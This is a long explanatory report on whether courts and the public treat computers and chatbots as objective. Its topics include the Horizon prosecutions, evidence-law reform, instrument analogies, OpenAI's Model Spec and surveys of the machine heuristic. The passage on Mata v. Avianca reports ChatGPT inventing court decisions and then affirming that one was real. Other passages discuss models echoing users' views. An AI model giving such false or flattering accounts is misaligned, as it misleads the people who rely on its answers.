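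A system can be extremely accurate overall and still be wrong in most of the cases that reach a prosecutor. Suppose accounting software serves 10,000 shops, handles 500 transactions a day in each, and makes one false entry per million transactions. It then makes five false entries a day, or 1,500 in a year of 300 trading days. If each false entry creates an apparent shortfall in a different shop, and 500 other shopkeepers steal that year, 2,000 shops will have a shortfall, and 1,500 of their shopkeepers, or 75%, will be innocent. The software gets 99.9999% of transactions right, but the prosecutor only looks at shops where money seems to be missing.

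### The Horizon prosecutions

In 1999, the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in its branches. Subpostmasters run local branches under contract, and the Post Office held them responsible for missing money. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded repayment, and it prosecuted many subpostmasters for offences such as theft and false accounting. It could do this without the police or the Crown Prosecution Service because English law allows private prosecutions.

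The Ministry of Justice says that hundreds of subpostmasters were wrongly convicted on false evidence from Horizon. Press reports give more exact figures, but these often count prosecutions rather than convictions, and they differ. GRIP's *Pressure grows to rethink UK legal stance on computer evidence* says the Post Office prosecuted 736 subpostmasters over 15 years. Legal Cheek's *Legal presumption in spotlight* reports more than 900 incorrect prosecutions of Post Office staff, but doesn't limit that figure to cases the Post Office brought.

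Seema Misra, who ran a Post Office branch in Surrey, went on trial for theft in 2010. Her defence questioned the reliability of Horizon, the Post Office's Fujitsu-built accounting system, and asked for more data about it. A Fujitsu engineer gave evidence for the prosecution. The jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant.

Mason's *The presumption that computers are reliable* describes a low threshold for rebutting the presumption, after which the party relying on the evidence has to prove that it is sound. In practice, though, a subpostmaster could see only what was on the branch's terminal and printouts. Fujitsu had the technical records, and the Post Office was the prosecutor, so a subpostmaster who knew only that the figures looked wrong had little chance of showing why.

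In December 2019 the High Court ruled on Horizon in a civil case brought by more than 500 people, most of them subpostmasters. The judge, Peter Fraser, found that bugs had caused shortfalls in branch accounts and that the original version of the system was "not remotely robust". Fujitsu staff could also change those accounts remotely. Fraser compared the Post Office's denials to maintaining that the earth is flat. The Court of Appeal quashed Misra's conviction and 38 others in April 2021, and in 2024 Parliament overturned hundreds more.

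It is hard to say how much the presumption contributed to this. The Court of Appeal found that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon properly and to disclose problems that would have helped the defence. With proper disclosure, many defendants could probably have rebutted the presumption, so the existing law might have been enough. Still, the presumption gave prosecutors a reason not to look for faults, because they could rely on it without looking and would have had to disclose any faults they found to the defence.

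The case also does little to show that people believed the computer because it had no stake in the result. The Post Office had money and a reputation to protect, and some of its staff had reason to know about the bugs. Jurors may have trusted the engineer or the Post Office as much as the machine.

### Attempts to change the English rule

The government asked for evidence on the presumption between January and April 2025. The justice minister Sarah Sackman criticised a "no questions asked" acceptance of digital evidence when she announced this, according to the Ministry of Justice. The Ministry proposed to reform the presumption only for evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, the output of fraud-detection programs and AI-generated material. The reform would not cover evidence that a device "merely captured or recorded", including text messages, digital photographs and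 breathalyser readouts.

That boundary is not very clear. A breathalyser calculates an alcohol level from a physical measurement, and a fault in the calculation could lead to an innocent driver being convicted. The Ministry wants a narrow scope mostly for practical reasons. Section 69 would now cover an enormous amount of material, and the Law Society of Ireland's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules* reports the Ministry's concern that requiring proof for every device could slow cases down.

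In the House of Lords on 11 February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, moved an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill to bring back section 69. According to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), she argued that the presumption had in effect reversed the burden of proof in some criminal cases. An earlier government had resisted a similar change because almost all criminal cases rely on computer evidence to some extent. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, argued in remarks published by Parallel Parliament that computer evidence should not be allowed "to remain above the law" precisely because it is so common.

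Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment and returned on 10 March with a more flexible one. It would have abolished the presumption but let courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. A text message whose contents both sides accepted would then not need the special proof required for a disputed Horizon balance. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, cited a letter in which the minister wrote that French courts require proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and that German systems must meet formal test protocols. As Parallel Parliament records, he pointed out that criminal justice in those countries had not stopped working.

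Lord Beamish, another campaigner, raised the cases of people convicted because of Capture, the system the Post Office used before Horizon. There are fewer than 30 such cases, and the first was on its way to the Court of Appeal. According to Parallel Parliament, Beamish saw the Post Office's opposition to that appeal as a continuation of "the argument that the computer cannot be wrong".

Arbuthnot had met the minister and thought she wanted to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts run cases, instead of a new statute. Chakrabarti withdrew the second amendment too. The Bill has since become the Victims and Courts Act 2026. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, which the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee made on 29 June, contain nothing on computer evidence, so the presumption was still in place that summer.

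Rules of procedure may not be enough to replace the presumption. In its *Minutes* (2026) for 12 June, the same committee agreed that its rules could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law. If the same limit applies to computer evidence, new rules could make prosecutors disclose more about a system but could not abolish the presumption.

### The proposed American rule on machine output

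In US federal courts, an expert who relies on a computer program has to show that the method is reliable. A party might avoid this by offering the output without an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules of evidence, gives the example of a witness who "pressed the button" on a facial recognition program but has no idea how it works. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces an abstract in which the law professor Jeffrey Bellin says that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the perpetrator.

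The committee drafted Rule 707 to close this gap and published it for comment in August 2025. It would cover machine output that would count as expert testimony if a person had given it. The party offering the output would have to show that it helps the judge or jury, is based on sufficient data, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case.

Public comments on the proposed rule were mixed. The American Association for Justice (2026) objected that "machine-generated" was far too broad, even with an exemption for simple scientific instruments. The Washington Legal Foundation argued in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) that the rule would probably encourage unreliable evidence. A few commenters said there was no problem to solve yet. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, replied that parties were already using AI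 output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

The committee revised the draft in May 2026. The new version covers only artificial intelligence and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system produced the evidence. In exceptional cases, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. An accompanying note suggests that judges ask whether the system's training data represent the relevant population, whether anyone has tested the system in similar circumstances, and whether independent evaluators have had access to it. These questions concern earned authority, as described in the previous section. A party would struggle to answer them for a chatbot's opinion about who committed a crime, since the party would need good evidence of how often such opinions are right.

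The note also recommends that judges consider telling jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable "simply because it was produced by a machine". English courts start from nearly the opposite position, although they presume only that the computer was working, and jurors can still reject its output.

Bellin would rather extend the rule against hearsay, which generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them outside court. Judges would treat a chatbot's answer much like a remark from an absent person and use the existing exceptions to help decide when to admit it. The committee thinks the hearsay rule probably does not fit, because its remedy is to bring the speaker to court for cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI system. Bellin replies that courts already use the hearsay framework to separate good statements by absent people from bad ones, and that these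 people are harder to understand than any machine.

Rule 707 is not in force. The committee declined to send the revised draft out for comment and decided to consult technical experts first, that autumn. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. More recently, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

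### Professionals who passed on false chatbot output

Lawyers and expert witnesses have also given courts false material from chatbots without meaning to. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a personal injury case in New York. Steven Schwartz, a lawyer with decades of experience, used ChatGPT for legal research, and the resulting brief cited court decisions that did not exist. He asked ChatGPT whether one of the decisions was real, and the reply was yes. Schwartz later said he had wrongly believed the website "could not possibly be fabricating cases on its own". The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on Schwartz, a colleague and their firm, partly because the lawyers had stood by the cases after the court questioned them.

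Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies deception and technology, submitted written expert testimony in *Kohls v. Ellison* (2025), a dispute over a Minnesota law on election deepfakes. The testimony cited two nonexistent articles and gave the wrong authors for a third. Hancock explained that he had used GPT-4o while drafting and had overlooked the false citations it generated. The judge excluded the testimony. Hancock knew a great deal about how AI can mislead people, so ignorance of that risk probably doesn't explain why he missed the errors.

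In June 2025, the High Court in London dealt with a claim against Qatar National Bank in which the claimant's side had cited 45 cases, 18 of which did not exist. The claimant had done the research himself with AI tools, and his solicitor relied on it without checking. The solicitor had deferred to his client, which is unusual, and may not have thought about the AI tools at all.

Courts now treat these errors as a routine danger, and Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking on AI Hits Pause* tells lawyers to expect sanctions for "ghost citations". But case reports cannot show that belief in a machine's objectivity, rather than haste, caused the mistakes. Schwartz's account comes closest, since he falsely believed that ChatGPT could not invent a case, but he gave it while facing punishment, and his belief did not concern the program's impartiality. A lawyer in a hurry might equally have copied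 a junior colleague's citations without looking them up.

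## Whether a language model resembles an instrument

People who defer to a thermometer have a good reason, because generations of experimenters tested thermometers and found out roughly how far to trust them. If a language model works in a similar way, its users have a good reason too. The history of instruments suggests five conditions that a trustworthy reading should meet:

- The reading depends on the object, by a route that people understand.
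- The reading does not depend on what the observer hopes to see.
- Someone who repeats the measurement gets nearly the same result.
- Someone has measured the instrument's error against a standard.
- Nobody has to choose between values at the moment of reading.

Few instruments meet all five conditions perfectly. For example, doctors used X-rays before they knew what some of the shadows meant. So it makes more sense to ask how far a model meets each one, and for which questions.

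### The route from the object to the answer

A thermometer in a baby's bath reads 38°C because the water warmed the liquid in the tube and the liquid expanded. If the water were cooler, the reading would be lower. A chatbot that answers the question "Is this bath too hot?" has no contact with the water. Its answer depends on the model's weights, the text of the prompt and the sampling procedure, as Bertina and Shakeri (2026) explain in *Irresponsible Counselors*. The weights hold information about baths because many people have written about baths. If the parent types in a temperature, the answer also depends on this particular bath.

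Nobody can trace that route in detail, though. *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (Resnik, 2025) gives an example of how indirect it can be. "Les Misérables" and "Thermopylae" rarely appear together, but each often appears near "outnumbered", so a model can learn that both involve a small force facing a much larger one. Models build further connections on top of connections like this, which makes them powerful but also means that nobody can say exactly why a given question produced a given answer. Outsiders often can't inspect the training text either. *Making Automation Work for Social Scientists* (Crockett, 2026) notes that OpenAI has not disclosed what its GPT models learned from.

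Users may not see everything that goes into the model. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes a chain of command in which the company's instructions come first, then those of the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's. Suppose a shop builds an assistant and instructs it to favour the shop's own brand of vacuum cleaner. A customer who asks which cleaner is best for pet hair sees the answer but not the instruction that helped produce it.

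A loose connection to the object also limits what people can learn from a model's mistakes. *From Archives to Algorithms* (Skarpelis, 2026) compares model output with archival records, which may be badly distorted but still come from real people and events. One such record is from the Nazi party's trial to expel Ludwig Ferdinand Clauss, a racial psychologist who had employed Margarete Landé, whom the regime classified as Jewish. Clauss argued that Landé's place between two worlds gave her insights that "Aryan" researchers lacked, which undermined the regime's claim that Jews could contribute nothing to science. Historians can learn from this contradiction because a real defendant made the argument. If a model simulated the trial and produced the same argument, the contradiction would be evidence about the model and its training text, not about what anyone believed in the 1940s.

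### The user's hopes

A parent's hope that the bath is cool enough doesn't affect the thermometer reading. Chatbot users, however, often reveal their hopes in the question, which could influence the answer. The answer should take relevant facts into account, such as a tenant's statement that the landlord gave two weeks' notice. But if the tenant adds only "I think I'm in the right", the verdict shouldn't change, because the facts of the case are the same. Experimenters can test this by sending the same facts many times with opposite stated views. If the verdicts differ by more than random sampling would explain, the stated view made the difference.

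Developers accept that such influence is a fault. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* states that ChatGPT "shouldn't simply echo your view or validate everything you say". This describes OpenAI's aim, and a later section covers experiments on how models behave.

### Asking the same question twice

Because of random sampling, the same question can get different answers. If a model answers a yes-or-no question with "yes" 60% of the time, two people who ask it will get opposite answers 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time. This variation gives users who hope for a particular answer another way to influence the result. Someone who wants to hear "no" and asks up to five times, in a new chat each time, has a 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%, chance of getting at least one "no".

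Thermometer readings vary too, but averaging them brings a user closer to the true temperature, unless the thermometer has a constant error. If the user asks the chatbot the yes-or-no question a thousand times, the share of yes answers gets closer to 60%, but that figure describes the model and may be a poor guide to whether the correct answer is yes.

A developer can remove most of this variation by always picking the most likely token and keeping the same version of the model, which leaves only small differences from the way computers round numbers. Users of a commercial chatbot usually don't have that control. Crockett complains that the outputs of proprietary models change unpredictably as engineers adjust the models behind the scenes, and recommends that scientists use open-source models with transparent documentation. This would make their results easier to reproduce, although a fixed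 model will also make the same mistakes each time.

### Known errors and built-in values

Developers measure a model's error with benchmarks, which are sets of test questions with known answers. If a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, its estimated error rate is 10%, with a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 1,000), or about 0.9 percentage points. This measurement gives a user some idea of how the model will do on similar questions. But a question such as which of two partners should apologise has no answer key. Researchers could use a human panel's verdict as the key, but then the score would measure agreement with the panel.

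A model's answers also depend on values it picked up from human ratings. A thermometer's makers choose a scale, and parents decide how hot is too hot, but neither choice affects how far the liquid rises. Resnik describes how Ouyang and colleagues, who trained an early instruction-following model at OpenAI, told their raters that harmful output could include "writing sexual or violent content if it's not asked for". If a novelist asks for a realistic battle scene, one rater might count that as asking for violence and another might not. Their ratings change the model's weights, and so affect the answers that other people get later.

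Raters' values shape a language model much as somebody's values shape the key to a multiple-choice test, but the key settles every case in advance. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to move her father into a care home. The answer will give some weight to his wish to stay at home and some to her exhaustion. Probably no rater considered that combination, so nobody chose those weights, but they still affect the advice.

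### The illusion of objectivity

In a 2024 paper in *Nature* about scientists' use of AI, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett warned of an "illusion of objectivity", the false belief that an AI tool has no standpoint or can represent every standpoint. Crockett writes that some scientists imagine language models as oracles that extract objective truths from the published literature, although the models "reflect the viewpoints of their engineers and those represented in their training data".

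Crockett is especially worried that models strengthen dominant viewpoints while making them harder to see. For example, a psychologist might replace survey respondents with a language model. A paper on an ordinary survey gives the respondents' ages and countries, so a critic can object that they were all American students. If the paper names only a model, the critic doesn't know whose opinions the model reproduces.

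This argument shows that models have a standpoint, but not how much it distorts a given answer. It could greatly affect advice about dividing housework fairly and barely affect an answer about the boiling point of ethanol. Messeri and Crockett were writing about scientists, so finding out whether ordinary users have the same illusion requires other evidence.

Resnik makes a bolder claim, that harmful bias is an inevitable result of how developers currently build language models. He starts with a neutral definition of bias as a tendency to stick to one's prior answer whatever the input:

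bias = 1 / D(P(answer | input) ‖ P(answer))

Here P(answer) is how likely each answer is before the model sees the input, P(answer | input) is how likely it is afterwards, and D, the relative entropy, measures how far apart the two are. A thermometer stuck at 20°C gives the same reading in every bath, so D is 0 and the bias is infinite. Suppose a model has to choose a pronoun for a nurse in a story, and starts with 90% for "she" and 10% for "he". The story then mentions the nurse's beard. If the model shifts only to 80% and 20%, D is about 0.04 and the bias is about 23. If it shifts to 10% and 90%, D is about 1.8 and the bias is about 0.6. Resnik offers this only as a first attempt, and stresses that prior tendencies are everywhere and often useful.

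He argues that a model can't separate harmful tendencies from useful ones. He gives three statements that are statistically true in the United States: nurses are healthcare workers, they are likely to wear blue clothing at work, and they are likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. It is fine to use blue work clothes to guess who is a nurse, but not to assume at a party that a woman in a dress is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit. Yet all three facts help a model predict text accurately, which is what training rewards.

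Resnik doesn't think that training on human ratings solves this. It replaces the biases of an enormous number of writers with those of far fewer raters. Developers also limit how far this training can move a model from its original weights, because otherwise the model may produce gibberish that happens to score well. He cites Hofmann and colleagues (2024), who found that models that described African Americans in positive terms, such as "intelligent" and "ambitious", still showed prejudice against their dialect.

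Resnik's argument explains well why predicting text doesn't produce an unbiased model. It is a less convincing reason to distrust models more than people, who also learn from biased speech. An inevitable bias can be small, and a small bias may matter less than a large one in a human adviser. Resnik says his main goal is to provoke discussion.

### Readings, testimony and other people's knowledge

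A model's answer might be closer to testimony than to an instrument reading. Testimony is what people learn by taking someone's word for it, and philosophers disagree about how much it differs from a reading. Richard Moran argues in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) that a speaker who tells someone something takes responsibility for its being true. A thermometer can't do that, and on this view a language model seemingly can't either. Ernest Sosa sees testimony and instrument readings as more alike in *Knowledge: Instrumental and Testimonial* (2006), since learning from a witness and learning from a gauge both depend on a reliable source. Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller take a middle position in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* (2020). They think machines can give "quasi-testimony" under some conditions without being like people in other respects.

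Bertina and Shakeri, who work at an AI company, worry about advice that seems understanding and neutral when no one person is clearly responsible for it. Their essay contains no new data and may overstate how hard it is to hold somebody responsible. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A company can therefore be held responsible for a chatbot's statements, at least when the chatbot speaks for the company.

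Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, offer an alternative to treating a model's output as either an instrument reading or testimony. They compare models to libraries, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use what others know. A market price summarises the knowledge of many buyers and sellers but leaves out most of the detail. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing, through the software, with thousands of earlier job applicants and the people who rated the model's answers.

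This view explains the evidence better than the comparison with a thermometer. It accounts for both how much information models can provide and their biases, which come from the interests and prejudices of the people who wrote the text. It also predicts where models will make the most errors. Farrell and colleagues expect them to be most accurate in situations that appear often in the training data and least accurate in rare or new ones. A question about the common cold should therefore be safer than one about an unusual local by-law, even if both answers sound equally confident.

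Users should check different things under each of the three views. Someone who treats the answer as an instrument reading should ask for the error rate on similar questions. Someone who treats it as testimony should ask who vouches for it and what they gain. Someone who treats it as a digest of other people's writing should ask who wrote the material and how much of it covers their question.

### The case for trusting a model more than a person

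A language model can be much less objective than a thermometer and still be a better source than the people a user would otherwise ask. A friend who hears about a quarrel has had one upbringing, knows a limited number of examples and probably favours one of the two people involved. A model has learned from a huge number of people who disagree with one another and can describe several positions that the friend has never heard of. Bertina and Shakeri describe a study of 50 dilemmas from newspaper advice columns, in which participants rated ChatGPT's advice as more balanced and more helpful than the columnists', though they still preferred to consult a human about their own problems. The ratings measure how balanced the advice seemed, so they are only weak evidence that it was less partisan.

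There is also a mathematical reason to pool views. Suppose each adviser's estimate of some quantity has an error with a standard deviation of 10, and any two advisers' errors have a correlation of ρ. The average of n advisers then has an error with a standard deviation of

10 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the average of 100 advisers has a standard deviation of 1. If ρ is 0.3, because the advisers read the same newspapers, the standard deviation is about 5.5. That is still a large improvement on one adviser, but adding more advisers would barely lower it, because averaging doesn't cancel the errors they share.

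A model doesn't simply average the views in its training text, and further training can favour some of them over others. Farrell and colleagues suggest building systems in which models with different perspectives debate each other, which might preserve more of the variety of views. Users can already put the same question to models from several companies, much as Regnault compared thermometers. But those models learn from overlapping text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between methods that fail in different ways.

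Benchmarks strengthen the case for models. Developers and outside researchers can test a model on 1,000 tax questions, which nobody has done with the user's brother-in-law. They can also check for partisanship by swapping the names of two political parties in a prompt to see whether the answer changes, and repeat the test on every new version. These tests work somewhat like calibration and have a similar limit. A good score on tax questions is little evidence of how well a model handles marital disputes, just as Regnault's tests did not cover hotter furnaces.

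Deferring to a model can be sensible on the kinds of factual questions on which it has been tested. The case for deferring is much weaker in personal disputes. A model may have been trained on many opinions about marriage, but its information about a particular marriage usually comes from one spouse.

### Proof checkers

Mechanical objectivity does hold in computer-checked mathematics. The proof assistant Lean lets a person or a language model write a theorem and its proof in a formal language. Lean's kernel, a small program, then checks that every step follows from the rules.

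A proof that the sum of two even numbers is even can write the numbers as 2m and 2n, then use the fact that 2m + 2n = 2(m + n). If a model writes 2mn instead of 2(m + n), the proof assistant's kernel rejects the step, however confident the model's explanation sounds. The kernel accepts a correct proof every time, regardless of who submits it or what result they hoped for.

Language models can now write machine-checkable proofs for research mathematics, and readers don't have to trust the model because a checker verifies the proof. The model may have sampled its steps at random and failed a thousand times first, but those failures don't weaken the proof that finally passes. By contrast, a "no" that a user gets by asking a chatbot repeatedly is very weak evidence. The objectivity comes from the checker, which would treat a human's proof the same way. A fault in the checker's kernel could still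 let a bad proof through, so mathematicians keep the kernel small and write independent checkers to compare with it.

People still have to judge whether the formal theorem means what they think it means. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. Someone who forgets this could state a different theorem from the one they intended, and the kernel would accept a valid proof of it. The kernel also doesn't check the model's summary of the result in ordinary English. Most questions people bring to chatbots, such as whether a free Saturday was open for plans, have no formal version to check.

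### What OpenAI means by objective

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. The February 2025 version included the instruction to "assume an objective point of view", which *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists as a user-level rule, meaning a default that users can explicitly override, for instance by asking for a one-sided essay. OpenAI also compared the behaviour it wanted to that of "a high-integrity human assistant", so it based its idea of objectivity on a trustworthy person rather than an instrument such as a camera.

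OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) argues that ChatGPT is useful for learning only if people "trust ChatGPT to be objective". Edwards (2025) read the research differently, as an attempt to stop the behaviour named in the article's headline, *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*. That aim is worthwhile, because an instrument's readings shouldn't depend on what the observer hopes to see, but a chatbot that doesn't flatter users' politics can still get facts wrong.

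The journalist Vauhini Vara criticised the Spec in *The Atlantic* the same year. In a passage that Briefly's *ChatGPT's Self-Serving Optimism* reproduces, she noted that the Spec had always called for an objective point of view, but that a "quiet September update" described the assistant's ideal behaviour in a way that seemed to conflict with this. According to *ChatGPT's Self-Serving Optimism* (2025), a notice from the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, Vara also quoted Daston and Galison's image of an "improvised contraption soldered together out of mismatched parts".

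That image fits objectivity as OpenAI uses the word, because a model can have one part of it without the others. A model could be neutral between political parties and still describe AI more hopefully than the evidence warrants, which would suit a company that sells AI. The October 2025 version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) lists protecting the company "from legal and reputational harm" among its goals. This is an ordinary aim for a business, but it means that a model with no interests of its own can still serve its developer's.

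OpenAI has since revised the Spec. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August update that clarified how models should handle false premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". A larger revision on 29 October reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Objectivity is not among them. The closest is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. A model could meet that standard while admitting that it has a standpoint.

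Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the old and new versions of the spec similar in philosophy, though OpenAI had removed or cut back guidance such as "love humanity" and "be curious". He regretted the change because OpenAI had treated these as matters of style. Someone who shares Vara's concern might consider a plainer manner an improvement, but it could also make the same biases harder to notice.

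The new Spec is further from mechanical objectivity than the word "objective" suggests. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values so that they can "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". Nineteenth-century scientists valued the camera because it exercised no judgement. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, the Spec does limit the model's judgement, warning against both optimising for immediate approval and privately deciding what someone "really" wants. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may point out that they might regret it, but it should not treat its prediction as the user's decision.

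## Surveys, interviews and chat records on how people see AI

Surveys can show whether ordinary users share the illusion of objectivity that Messeri and Crockett warned scientists about, but the results depend heavily on the questions. For example, many Americans think a computer would treat job applicants more evenly than a person would, but most don't want it to choose who gets the job.

### The machine heuristic

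In 2008 the communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar proposed that people judge online information partly by mental shortcuts triggered by features of the website or program. One of these is the machine heuristic. In its positive form, a reader who sees that software picks the headlines on a news site may assume that the selection is free of ideological bias because software has no ideology. The same reader can also hold the negative form, assuming that software lacks the human judgement to tell which stories matter. *When AI admits its flaws*, a study of advertising, predicts that people who learn that a machine made an advert will see the advert as objective but also cold and impersonal.

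Yang and Sundar published a scale for measuring the heuristic in 2024. They collected descriptions of machines and gave them to 448 people in a survey with fixed answers. They then used exploratory factor analysis, which groups items that people tend to answer alike, and surveyed 411 people to test whether the same groups appeared in new data. They ended up with seven items that measure how strongly someone holds the heuristic, plus six sets of labels for machines: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex.

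The seven items should rise and fall together because they all reflect one underlying belief. The labels are more like separate components of the machine heuristic, as income and education are of social class, so someone can call machines efficient without calling them fair. Only "fair" comes close to perceived objectivity, which means a person could hold the heuristic mostly because they admire machines' speed or expertise.

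Older questionnaires had trouble combining these beliefs. *Are you aware of what you are watching?* (2022), a study of video recommendations, measured trust in machines with three statements: that machines are more objective than humans at a task, that they make better ethical decisions, and that their decisions do not harm others. Researchers often check whether such items belong together with Cronbach's alpha. For k items with an average correlation of r and similar variances, it is roughly

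α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The three statements had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.56, which implies an average correlation between answers of only about 0.3. This is unsurprising, because someone may think a machine is objective and still not want its opinion on a moral question such as euthanasia. Averaging the three answers would hide the difference between these two attitudes.

A high alpha doesn't settle what a scale measures. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs not because of but despite being perceived as AI* used seven machine-heuristic items with an alpha of 0.97, so their average correlation was about 0.8. In two of them, people rated how far they agreed that they trusted AI over humans for conversations about their beliefs, and that AI was better at such conversations. Neither item mentions objectivity, and someone could agree with both because they find a chatbot patient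 or because it won't repeat what they say to people they know.

### Interviews about trust in AI

*When the source is a bot* used interviews to study how people evaluate information from Google and from Bing Chat, an early Microsoft chatbot. A dozen participants gave reasons for trusting Bing Chat that the researchers classed as the machine heuristic. One unemployed young adult said, "This technology knows everything. What do I know compared to it?" Another said it had never occurred to them to open the sources the chatbot gave. The researchers did not see the heuristic when participants used Google, where they scrolled through the results and decided which to view. The researchers suggest that the chat format may explain the difference, because the chatbot writes the answer itself.

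These remarks are good evidence of deference, particularly the first, where the speaker explicitly ranks their own knowledge below the machine's. They are weaker evidence of a belief in objectivity, because people might also say that an opinionated professor knows everything. A social work student who also trusted the chatbot could hardly give a reason: "I don't know, I just really trusted it."

The best-known study of AI's authority over users, *"Because AI is 100% right and safe"* (2022), predates ChatGPT. Kapania and colleagues interviewed 32 people in India and surveyed 459, and about 79% of respondents accepted AI decisions. The researchers argue that AI had a kind of legitimate power over people's actions that did not depend on evidence of what the systems could do. They describe four accompanying attitudes: faith, forgiveness, self-blame and gratitude. Users who blame themselves when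 an app fails will not learn much about how often it makes mistakes.

Kapania and colleagues note that most earlier research took place in communities that were sceptical of AI, whereas many people in India saw it as something to aspire to. Their results are therefore a reason not to generalise from American samples. The results also concern attitudes to AI in general, at a time when few people had used a chatbot that could argue back, so the 79% may not apply to today's chatbots.

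### What the public thinks AI is fair at

In a December 2022 Pew Research Center survey of 11,004 American adults, 47% thought AI would do better than humans at evaluating all job applicants in the same way, while 15% thought it would do worse. But 71% opposed letting AI make the final hiring decision, and 7% were in favour. Since 47% and 71% add up to 118%, at least 18% of respondents must have thought AI would be more even-handed and also opposed giving it the final say.

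That combination is reasonable, because a program can be procedurally objective, evaluating everyone in the same way, and still reject every applicant over fifty. In Pew's 2025 comparison of the American public with AI experts, 55% of the public said they were highly concerned about bias in AI decisions. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025* found a similar split over journalism. On balance, people expected AI to make news cheaper and more up to date, but less accurate and less trustworthy.

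In *Heartless Rulez! Mechanical objectivity, empathic understanding, and the permissibility of AI*, the sociologist Schenk (2025) tested two possible reasons why people accept or reject AI in a position of power. One is mechanical objectivity, which Schenk defines as the impersonal application of rules. The other is empathic understanding, the capacity to share other people's feelings and motives. The two can conflict. If a driver returns to their car three minutes late because they were helping a friend find her keys, a warden who applies the rule strictly would ticket them like any other late driver, while an empathetic warden might let them off.

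Schenk ran a survey experiment with 793 university students in Switzerland about using AI to judge criminal cases. Both mechanical objectivity and empathic understanding affected how permissible the students found this. Students with a strong social orientation, meaning a need for contact and solidarity with others, were especially sceptical of an AI judge because it cannot empathise.

Schenk's study is unusually direct evidence that mechanical objectivity is still a reason people accept machines, more than a century after scientists applied it to photographs, and that people weigh it against another ideal. However, Schenk studied whether AI should be allowed to judge, not whether students would accept a chatbot's verdict on their own quarrels. The participants were also university students in a country with high trust in its courts, who may weigh the two ideals differently from other people.

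### Why the wording matters

Answers to survey questions about AI and bias can change with small differences in what "AI" refers to and whom respondents compare it with. Pew's hiring survey took place within weeks of ChatGPT's release, so many respondents were probably imagining software that sorts CVs rather than a chatbot. "Less biased than humans" could mean less biased than a judge or than a relative, and a person may well agree with one and not the other.

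Question format matters too, because some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read. Suppose 30% of respondents think machines are more objective than people, 50% think people are more objective, and 20% have no view but agree with any statement. Then 50% will agree with a survey statement that machines are more objective, but 70% will agree with one that people are. Reported separately, these results would seem to contradict each other. A question that offers both options, plus "about the same" and "not sure", reduces this problem.

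Even when a survey question is well designed, people may form their opinion only as they answer it. Someone who has never considered whether a chatbot is impartial can still tick a box about it. A belief formed this way can't explain why that person deferred to a chatbot's advice before the survey.

### Political slant

People are less likely to describe chatbots as neutral when they read actual answers about politics. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Westwood, Grimmer and Hall showed about 10,000 Americans pairs of answers from 24 models to 30 political questions, and collected about 180,000 judgements. For 18 of the questions, respondents saw nearly all the models' answers as leaning left. Both Democrats and Republicans saw this slant, although Republicans thought it was stronger. When the researchers prompted the models to be neutral,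 respondents saw less slant.

Republicans and Democrats agreed, so the result is harder to dismiss as Republican hostility to technology companies. Their agreement does not prove that the answers were slanted, since an accurate answer can favour one side. The study also told people to look for slant and gave them a second answer for comparison. Someone who asks a chatbot about rent control at home sees one answer and may not be thinking about slant. The study therefore shows that Americans can recognise a political lean when they look for one, but not how often they look.

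### Asking Grok to settle disputes

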